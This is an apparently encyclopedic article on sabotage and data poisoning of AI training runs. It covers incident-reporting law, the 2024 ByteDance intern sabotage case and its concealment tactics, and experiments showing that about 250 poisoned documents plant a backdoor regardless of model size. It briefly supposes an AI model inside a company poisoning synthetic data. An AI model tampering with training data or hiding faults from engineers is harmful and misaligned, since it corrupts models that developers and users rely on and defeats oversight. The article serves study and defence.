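# Sabotage and data poisoning of AI training runs as reportable incidents

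## What a training run is and how it can be tampered with

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. It lasts from hours to months and uses data that the developer has collected, bought or generated. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so a person who interferes with the data, the code or the machines during a run can change the finished model without leaving anything in it that a reviewer would recognise as an alteration.

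Interference takes two main forms. Sabotage is deliberate interference by someone with access to the systems that run the training, such as an employee. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns, and an outsider can do it. An engineer who slips doctored examples into an internal dataset is doing both. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to report certain events, and many companies are also subject to older cybersecurity rules. Under most of these rules, whether an event must be reported depends on its consequences. For tampering, those depend on where in the run it happened and what it did to the model.

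### From collected data to a released model

Developers seldom publish the day-to-day history of a run, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how the team trained six open models, the largest with about 379 billion weights. A closed commercial laboratory may guard its runs more tightly, though the stages are broadly the same.

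Training starts with data. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Almost anyone could get text into this kind of data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a personal website or blog post may end up in a model's training data. But *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat assessment with recommendations for the US government, observes that an outsider cannot be sure that planted text will survive the developer's filters, or have the intended influence if it does.

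Employees who choose the sources and write the filters are much better placed to tamper with the data, as are the people who run the models that generate synthetic training text. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of such text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that a rogue employee, or an AI model working inside the company, could poison synthetic data, among other things.

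Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 such steps, each covering about 34 million tokens. Engineers track the error, called the loss, which should fall smoothly. They can also change the training code and its settings, and administrators control the machines. The K2 Team ran its training under dedicated accounts on a cluster shared with other work, so the run's security depended partly on the separation between accounts. Outsiders have a narrower way in, through the open-source libraries that training code depends on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts those libraries as part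 of the source code that an attacker might control.

Seniority is a poor guide to who can damage a training run. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, but junior engineers work directly with the data, pipelines and weights and draw less attention. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, makes a similar point using the 2024 ByteDance case, in which an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code.

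Because machines fail, the training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the run can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones, and copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Anyone who can write to such storage could replace a checkpoint with a doctored one, and the run would resume from the substitute. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign checkpoints cryptographically so that a substitute fails the check. They worry less about crude edits to the weights, because the loss would jump and the engineers would see it.

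Fine-tuning covers the shorter stages that shape the model's behaviour. The K2 Team first continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a bridging stage it calls mid-training. It then trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning. Each copy attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training reinforced whatever had scored well. The team merged the five copies and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. All the work after mid-training took 13.3 days of training time. The datasets at this stage are smaller and mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, although some developers train on users' ratings of answers or collect examples from large numbers of outside contributors. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, because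 they expect attacks to come from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff. A saboteur could also tamper with the checking program, because its scores determine what the model learns to do.

At release, the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access. If it publishes them, downstream users, the people and companies who adapt or build on someone else's model, may fine-tune the model and pass it on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security study, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of threats to AI-assisted programming, nobody who receives a bad checkpoint can check its weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The original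 developer may still have older checkpoints to return to, but it has to know when the tampering began to pick one from before then, and it may have deleted that one to save space.

### A stopped run, a weaker model, a hidden behaviour

Security specialists judge harm to an information system by its effect on three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged. Tampering with a training run harms integrity or availability, depending on its effect.

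The most obvious effect is that the run stops or wastes computing power. Suppose an employee shuts down a colleague's run every night. The developer restarts it each morning from the last checkpoint, loses some hours of work each time, and finishes weeks late with much the same model it would have had anyway. This is an availability problem, although if the employee did it by altering code, it also compromised the integrity of the training system, but not of the model. Banerjee and Aarne do not study attacks that slow AI development in this way, but they call them quite plausible.

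Such losses can be mistaken for the effects of ordinary faults. The K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine, but its largest model also needed deeper rollbacks. During pretraining, the run went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a sudden spike in the training loss, and the deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a deeper rollback got it past the problem. Nobody suggests that this was anything but the normal instability of a large run. If a saboteur caused a few more interruptions in a run like that, they might be mistaken for bad luck for quite a while.

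Tampering can also make the model worse without crashing the run. Large runs split their arithmetic across many processors, which must then add up their partial results. If the code skips this step, each processor continues with only its own part of the sum, and the resulting model can be less accurate. This is an integrity problem because the weights are wrong even though the system stays available throughout.

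Faults of this kind often happen by accident. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for catching them, reproduced 11 known cases from two NVIDIA software libraries for training large models and found three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 18 documented silent training errors and found that testing the model's own code before training could not have caught 15 of them, because the faults were in the training loop, the handling of data or the communication between processors. A deliberate fault could look just like an accidental one, so a developer that finds a fault may be unable to tell whether it was an attack or a bug.

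Banerjee and Aarne consider a degraded model relatively easy to detect, since developers measure performance constantly. That is convincing for a large loss of ability, but a small one is harder to spot because the developer usually has no untampered copy of the model for comparison and may simply conclude that the run was disappointing. A family of models trained on the same data provides a partial basis for comparison. Four of the K2 models shared a dataset, and their loss curves nearly coincided once scaled to a common endpoint, so a clear deviation in one model would at least have given the developer a reason to investigate.

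Sources differ on how to classify attacks that degrade a model. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" only for degraded performance and classify it as an integrity problem. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance as an availability problem, reasoning that a bad enough model is unusable. Integrity is the better fit for a model that still works, but less well than it should.

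The remaining effect is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, often a word or phrase. Anthropic and its research partners built a harmless example. Given the opening of a document, their model continued it in fluent prose, but when a chosen keyword was added to the end of the opening, it produced random words and symbols. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant this backdoor in models of every size the researchers tested.

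A backdoor compromises a model's integrity without interrupting the service. The model answers normally until somebody supplies the trigger, and its scores on standard tests may not change because those tests do not contain the trigger. The alarm on the largest K2 run tracked only the training loss, to guard against instability. A few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens would barely change that loss.

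### What makes an event reportable

Governments run reporting systems in many fields so that regulators and companies can learn from things that go wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives examples from transport. The US road safety agency takes reports of vehicle defects, and NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Some systems are voluntary. A legal duty to report has to specify which events must be reported, which person or company must report them, to whom, and by when.

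California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a model's developer to report any "critical safety incident", a term the law defines, to the California Office of Emergency Services. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, the developer has fifteen days to report, or twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act has the same structure but uses the term "serious incident" and sets different deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives these as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise.

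Every part of this scheme is hard to apply to tampered training runs. The deadline for reporting a backdoor could count from at least three dates: the day someone planted it, the day the developer found it, or the day someone used it. It may be unclear who must report a poisoned dataset, because it may have passed from a supplier to a developer to a downstream user before anyone noticed. The report might go to a cybersecurity agency or an AI regulator, depending on which kind of event this is.

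The definition of a reportable incident causes the most trouble. Legislators wrote most reporting duties for injuries, leaks of personal data and outages, and tampering may cause none of these. If an employee shuts down a training run every night, customers notice no outage. A slightly weakened model gives slightly worse answers, and a dormant backdoor has not yet harmed anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), depend on harm that has already happened. Even SB 53, which names unauthorised modification of a model's weights, makes it reportable under that heading only if it results in death or bodily injury.

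Tampering is also hard to report because its harm can appear long after the training run. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented case, set in 2028, in which a foreign intelligence service poisons the training data of a widely used coding agent. For the first weeks after release, there is no injury, leak or outage to report, while banks and government agencies install the flawed software that the agent writes. The attackers then exploit the flaws, and the developer traces them to its own model nine months later.

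## The ByteDance sabotage case, 2024 to 2026

The best-known case of alleged sabotage happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University who had been an intern in its commercialisation technology team since 2021, for interfering with model training. Tian admits that he stopped or stalled a colleague's training jobs a few times. Five former colleagues allege that he tampered with training for months, disguised the tampering and crippled two projects. A court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan, but ByteDance has appealed and the judgment is unpublished, so there is no public finding on which account is right.

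Chinese headlines usually call the case a "poisoning". Tian rejects the word, and his colleagues mostly describe sabotage of code and machines rather than data poisoning.

### Rumours, a denial and a lawsuit

The public first heard of the case in October 2024, as a rumour on Chinese social media. 80 Level's *An intern sabotaged TikTok's AI models, allegedly costing ByteDance millions* gives the version that spread abroad, in which malicious code supposedly slowed or halted training on more than 8,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and cost over $10 million in computing power, wasted time and researchers' wages.

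ByteDance replied on 19 October. It confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training for a research project and that it had dismissed him, but it called the figures seriously exaggerated and offered none of its own. Futurism reported that ByteDance also said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, covered the dismissal for Fortune two days later under a headline that still put the damage at the rumoured $10 million.

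On 5 November ByteDance sent all its staff a disciplinary notice about conduct it dated to June and July 2024. The text appears in Phoenix Tech's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a profile of Tian on a Chinese news site. According to ByteDance, Tian was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and he wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of the team's research project. ByteDance said the attacks wasted resources.

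The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on 25 November. The company asked for 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million at the time), 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. However, it maintained that its official projects and other business had not suffered, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much, was unusual.

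People inside ByteDance told Phoenix Tech that the company had at first left the matter to Tian's university, but went to court because Tian kept telling people that another intern was responsible and had complained to the police that he was the victim of false rumours. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a screenshot that circulated in October 2024. In it, Tian seems to say that he had left ByteDance after finishing a paper, and that somebody else then exploited a loophole to change the code and blamed him.

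Tian now denies that he ever blamed anyone else. He says that ByteDance had asked him who was writing about the affair online, and that after checking with the company, he went to the police so they could find out.

### What the court decided

In December 2024 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, gave a best paper award to a paper on VAR, a new method of generating images, with Tian as first author. The organisers said they had considered only the scientific merit of the papers. The court's judgment almost certainly came after the award, although some news stories reverse the order, including Yang (2026), *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. Phoenix Tech dates the award to 4 December, nine days after the court accepted the case, and Chinese civil procedure gives a defendant fifteen days to file a defence. Press reports do not give the date of the judgment, and Phoenix Tech's profile of July 2026 describes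 the lawsuit without mentioning any ruling.

Bloomberg, whose reporters had reviewed the ruling, made its terms widely known in October 2026. Phoenix Tech's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the court found Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and made him forfeit all his wages. The court rejected ByteDance's claim in tort (the civil law of wrongful damage) and the request for an apology, according to Phoenix Tech's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

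The small award does not show that Tian's version is right, because the result fits either account. An intern who shuts down a colleague's jobs on his own initiative has presumably broken his contract, whether he did it five times or for five months. Only the court's findings of fact would show what it thought had happened.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The forfeited wages seem to come on top of the 500,000 yuan in Bloomberg's account. Tian says that 500,000 yuan is about what he earned in three years as an intern plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. If he is describing how the court arrived at the figure, it may already include the wages, and he would owe much less in total.

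ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026, according to Zimubang's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares the competing accounts point by point.

### Tian's account

Tian told his story at length on the Chinese podcast *Elsewhere* on 12 October 2026. Four days earlier, news had broken that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company at a valuation of $200 million.

Tian said that a new intern, whom he called A, joined the team in 2024 and began occupying GPUs meant for others. A then started shutting down other people's jobs, mostly those of quieter colleagues. The team complained to its leader, who did not solve the problem. Tian recalled that one colleague submitted no jobs one evening, expecting A to kill them.

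Tian had ChatGPT write a program that could stop or stall a job, and ran it manually against A's jobs. He said he did this about five times over about ten days so that A's excess GPUs would go back to everyone else. He also said he had never been short of GPUs himself and had "absolutely" not touched anyone else's experiments. He described his motive as a simple sense of justice, conceded that he had answered violence with violence, and said he had apologised at a large internal meeting at the end of July 2024. He denied that the interference went on for two months, but acknowledged that five times in ten days was, in a way, continuous.

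### The colleagues' account

Less than thirteen hours after the podcast appeared, former members of the team published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters on the code-hosting site GitHub. Five people signed it, including the first author of LlamaGen, an image-generation project by the team, and two joint first authors of Goku, a video-generation project.

The colleagues date the first sabotage to March 2024, three months earlier than the date in ByteDance's notice. LlamaGen was then a small project led by an intern and run on fewer than 100 GPUs. To learn how pictures relate to captions, it used the output of an existing language model, which Tian supplied. The colleagues allege that he had added random noise to that model's weights without changing their overall size. Training went badly for no visible reason until LlamaGen's lead author downloaded a clean copy of the language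 model. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time. Of all the allegations, this one comes closest to data poisoning, because LlamaGen learned partly from the corrupted output.

Goku started in April, two months after OpenAI showed its video model Sora. At first it received about as many GPUs as Tian's project, a version of VAR that generates images from text. In June ByteDance's managers began to favour Goku. According to the colleagues, Goku had by then become the main target.

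They allege that some faults stopped the work and others damaged the model while it trained. In the first kind, individual processes in a large job died, or one machine very occasionally failed to exchange results with the others, which left the whole job hanging. In the second, the program that adjusts the weights sometimes moved them in the direction that increased the error, or took larger steps than it should have, while the logs showed normal values. Invalid numbers that would ordinarily have alerted the engineers were hidden, so a ruined model could go on training for days.

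A further group of changes made all this hard to investigate. Training programs normally shuffle their data in a repeatable order, so that engineers can replay a run and watch a fault happen again. The colleagues say that Tian made the order different every time. They also say that he restored the modification dates on the files he had altered, and left a hidden channel through which he could send commands to the training machines. (Security engineers would call that channel a backdoor, but it was a way into the computers and had nothing to do with the trained model's behaviour.)

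The symptoms looked like the hardware and numerical faults common in large runs. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (Junze, 2026), a commentary on the affair, gives an example from the statement in which a program would run properly on 99 machines but not on one other, which would work again after engineers restarted it. At the worst point, Goku could not train for more than two or three hours without a failure. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns monitoring it around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. Tian was in the group chat about the faults and attended the meetings. The colleagues allege that he used what he learned there to adjust his code as they got closer to the cause.

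Tian's work helps explain why an intern had so much access. Junze points out that research interns at ByteDance did much of the core work, that Tian ran a project with more than 1,000 GPUs, and that people who debug large runs need to log in to the machines and change the software. Team members could also write to one another's folders on shared storage, so they didn't have to make several copies of very large files. According to Junze, ByteDance's security staff watched for break-ins and leaks but did not monitor for employees quietly spoiling colleagues' experiments.

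The colleagues also accuse Tian of faking progress on his own project. They say the model he gave the team to test every day was PixArt, an openly available image generator, and that his real model was training badly. He allegedly had the word "City" added to every request so that nobody could reproduce the pictures with PixArt and notice. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. If true, this would not be sabotage of a training run, and Junze notes that the colleagues have published no technical evidence for it.

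### How strong the evidence is

The colleagues offer more evidence than Tian does. They say that on 30 July 2024 a team member found altered code in the training software on one machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. When the team leader asked him why, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal folder that the team matched to the faults of the previous months. To support the LlamaGen allegation, the colleagues reproduce what they say is a record of a code change Tian submitted in March.

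All of this evidence comes from ByteDance's internal systems, and outsiders cannot check it against the originals. It is more direct for July than for the spring. A login record links Tian to one machine, and the files, if genuine, show that he had the means to cause many different faults, but neither shows how many of Goku's failures he caused.

Some failures would have happened even without sabotage. Huxiu cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 800 GPUs would fail about once every two and a half days. The colleagues say Goku's training initially broke off every day or two, which is not much worse, especially for a new project whose code was probably less mature than Meta's. A failure every two or three hours is about 25 times Meta's rate per GPU. Ordinary bad luck doesn't explain that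 rate well, but a serious bug might.

The main allegations also long predate the podcast, so they were not invented in response to it. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous open letter published after the prize, had already accused Tian of sabotaging at least two projects over five months. It mentions altered training software, irreproducible randomness and changes to colleagues' weights. The 2026 statement added names and documents. The letter does not independently confirm the statement, since the same people may have written both.

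Journalists at Phoenix Tech looked up three of the named witnesses, the only ones they listed, and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of Goku. The three were therefore probably in a position to know what happened, but they are not neutral, because they are accusing someone who they believe ruined months of their work.

Tian has offered his word and, at the host's request, an oath that his research career should suffer if he was lying. Parts of his account are hard to reconcile with the files. Junze observes that a plan to stop one person's jobs does not explain code that silently corrupts training. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) also questions the motive, because if he wanted to free GPUs for other people, corrupting a run was a bad way to do it. The GPUs stay busy producing nothing. A job that hangs usually keeps its GPUs occupied too, and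 Tian says he stalled some of A's jobs. Z Finance adds that LlamaGen was using too few GPUs in March for anyone to accuse it of hoarding them.

Tian also probably could not have harmed only A. Goku was a team project, so if A's jobs were Goku jobs, stopping them delayed other people too. But the colleagues' evidence does not disprove what Tian says about A's behaviour. A might have been killing people's jobs while Tian was doing much more damage than he admits.

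ByteDance's notice falls between the two. It describes two months of malicious attacks, far more than Tian concedes, but dates them from June and does not name the projects. Of the three accounts, only this one comes from an organisation with full access to the records, and ByteDance had questioned Tian by then. However, the company had its own interests, since it wanted the damage to look small in public and was seeking 8 million yuan in court.

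Neither ByteDance nor Tian had answered Phoenix Tech's questions about the new material by 13 October, and Zimubang knew of no court finding on it as of 16 October.

### What the lost computing might have cost

Press reports do not explain how ByteDance arrived at 8 million yuan. A rough estimate can at least show which accounts of the incident would make that figure reasonable.

Z Finance describes a cluster of about 100 machines with several hundred GPUs. We assume 800 GPUs, since such machines commonly hold eight each, and value an hour on one GPU at 15 yuan, or about $2. For Tian's version, we assume that each of his five stoppages wasted five hours of the whole cluster's time, counting the work lost since the last checkpoint and the time before somebody restarted the job. For the other two versions, we assume that half of the cluster's work was wasted throughout the period in question.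 The colleagues' version also includes a month of half-wasted work on LlamaGen's 100 GPUs.

| Account | Period of interference | GPU-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | Five stoppages in ten days | 20,000 | 0.3 million yuan |
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | 586,000 | 8.8 million yuan |
| The five colleagues | One month in spring, then May to July 2024 | 919,000 | 13.8 million yuan |

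The middle figure is close to what ByteDance claimed. That may well be a coincidence, since the result would halve if a quarter of the work had been wasted. Still, a claim of 8 million yuan is plausible for two months of serious disruption on a cluster of this size, even without the wages of the engineers who spent the summer looking for the cause, but it is far too high for five stoppages. The 500,000 yuan awarded would pay for the whole cluster for less than two days. However, if the court based the award on Tian's wages and ByteDance's legal costs, it was not an estimate of lost computing.

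At the same price, the rumoured $10 million would mean about 25 days of idle time for 8,000 GPUs, ten times as many GPUs as assumed here. The open letter does refer to experiments on thousands of GPUs. If Goku's cluster was that large, the estimates for the notice and the colleagues would rise in proportion, and ByteDance's claim would start to look modest.

### Why this was a civil case

In a separate case, an engineer in Beijing was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison after deleting 89 TB of AI training data. Reports disagree on whether the deletion was intentional.

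That question matters in Chinese law. Article 286 of the Criminal Law makes it an offence to delete or alter data in a computer system, or to interfere with its operation, if the consequences are serious. Especially serious consequences carry a prison sentence of five years or more, which would fit the Beijing sentence. The offence requires intent, because Chinese law punishes negligence only where a provision covers it, and Article 286 does not. If the court convicted the engineer under Article 286, it must have concluded that the deletion was deliberate, whatever the engineer believed about the value of the data.

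The same article could in principle cover sabotage of a training run, since it extends to interference as well as deletion. The amount ByteDance claimed would also have been large enough. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and its chief prosecutors, a loss of 10,000 yuan can count as serious and one of 50,000 yuan as especially serious, and ByteDance claimed 160 times the higher figure.

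The simplest explanation for the difference is that ByteDance chose to sue. Police and prosecutors bring criminal cases of this kind, and no press account mentions a criminal complaint by the company or any charge against Tian. The difficulty of proof may also have been a factor. Prosecutors can easily show that a dataset is missing and measure the loss, but in a sabotaged run they would have to separate the failures the defendant caused from those that would have happened anyway.

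The court was deciding ByteDance's civil claim, and nobody had asked it to rule on whether Tian had committed a crime. Its finding of breach of contract therefore does not support Yang's conclusion that his conduct fell short of one.

### Who was told

ByteDance informed Tian's university and two industry bodies, the Sunshine Integrity Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance, through which Chinese companies cooperate against fraud and staff misconduct. It had informed at least some of them by the time of its public statement in October 2024. The university has not disclosed what action, if any, it took.

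ByteDance first commented publicly on 19 October, eleven weeks after the team found the altered code, and only because rumours were already circulating. It notified all staff two and a half weeks after that. The detailed allegations about how the tampering worked came from the open letter and the colleagues' statement, not from the company.

No report to a regulator is known. China has rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but it is unclear whether damage to an internal research project would have met their thresholds, and ByteDance said no commercial product was affected. The university and the two alliances had reason to care about Tian's conduct as a student and an employee, but none of them was responsible for AI security or in a position to warn other developers what to look for in their own training runs.

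## How a few poisoned documents plant a backdoor

Most of what Tian's former colleagues allege would have required a login to the training machines. Data poisoning only requires getting text into the training data. The obvious protection is dilution, since a language model learns from billions or trillions of tokens and a few hundred bad documents should have little effect.

Researchers used to ask what percentage of the training data an attacker had to control, which assumed that clean data dilutes the poison. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, about the length of two thousand novels. If the percentage determines whether an attack works, the largest models should be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most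 data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the datasets grew. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The gibberish backdoor described earlier comes from their experiments, and it needed only about 250 documents at every model size tested.

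### 72 models and a nonsense backdoor

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

Four model sizes and three doses make 12 combinations. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. This brought the total to 24 combinations, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run, which produced 72 models.

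Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, which taught the model to predict gibberish after the trigger. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. Anthropic says the team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

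The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a passage of N tokens to which the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

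The attack failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where the rise at the end of training was above 200. The table gives approximate final values for the models trained on the standard amount of data, and the number of documents of the same length an attacker would need to control 0.1% of each dataset.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
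|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is about one token in every 620,000 of the largest dataset. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although the poison in its data was about 22 times as concentrated as in the largest model's. With 500 documents, the rises were similar across all four model sizes, between 355 and 460.

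The timing of the backdoors is even better evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. These documents were spread evenly, so a model halfway through training had seen about half of them. In the runs with 500 documents, the models started to produce gibberish between about 25% and 55% of the way through, after about 125 to 275 documents. In the runs with 250, the two largest models started 55% to 60% of the way through, after about 140 to 150 documents. By then they had read far more clean text than the models in the 500-document runs had at the same stage of learning the backdoor, but the extra clean text seems to have made little difference. The runs with 100 documents may have failed because they ended before the models had seen enough poisoned documents.

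### Why the count can matter more than the share

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, attacking a larger training run takes no more work. Larger datasets also draw on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents. But Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might appear to, because their main difficulty is getting any poisoned documents into a particular developer's dataset, rather than writing more of them. Attackers also have to act first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

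Souly and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the result. They note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. They also offer a hypothesis about training steps, based on a second set of experiments with a different behaviour.

In these experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The team wanted to know whether this specific change would follow the same pattern as gibberish, which is a general breakdown of the model's output. They took a published checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. The backdoor reached a similar success rate once the model had seen the same number of poisoned documents, whether the poison made up 0.1% of the data or 5%.

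The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned documents in total when many of them shared a batch. A training program processes documents in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch, which is called a gradient step. The paper suggests that a model has to go through a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Putting fifty poisoned documents in one batch instead of fifty separate batches reduces the number of those steps from fifty to one.

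In a real attack, the poisoned documents would mostly be spread thinly anyway. The largest K2 model trained for 450,000 steps, and if 250 documents were scattered at random across them, probably no two would land in the same batch.

However, the required number of steps cannot be constant. In another test on Pythia, four batches made up entirely of poisoned text were enough for a strong backdoor. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the model trained on about 4,100 poisoned sequences in four steps. The team repeated the test at checkpoints roughly a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through pretraining. Four batches were enough each time, even though the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

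There is some theoretical support for the idea that a small share of poisoned data can be enough. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a classifier simple enough to solve exactly and calculates how strong a trigger must be when an attacker controls a share π of the data. If the classifier works with fixed features, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2), so cutting the share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it learns its own features, as modern networks do, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong.

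That makes the experimental result less surprising but does not fully explain it. The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest to the largest of the four model sizes. The second formula would still require a trigger about twice as strong to offset that drop, whereas the actual trigger was the same in every model. However, a language model is very different from a simple classifier, and the larger models also differed in how much they could learn from an example.

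The percentage of poisoned text still matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Diluting the corrupted text with clean text therefore protects a model against someone who wants to make it worse overall. Backdoors are probably different because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean text does almost nothing to teach the model to ignore it.

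### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, this time with a harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless the request contained the trigger.

The amount of clean data hardly affected the result, even when the team increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to the success rates, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. An 80% success rate would take about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. These figures are only a guide, because the team warns that other formulas would fit the same data.

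The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service and found that it needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. In a version of the language-switching test, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models.

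The required number also depends on settings an attacker may not know, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the team lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to pass the same 80% mark.

Later work confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning, but the number needed varies a lot. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples decided whether a backdoor took hold, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The choice of examples can matter just as much. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, but success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending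 on which examples were poisoned. Most experiments pick the examples at random, so they may underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

### Clean data that activates the poison

In the experiments so far, adding clean data made little difference to the backdoor. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the poison had almost no effect until they added clean data.

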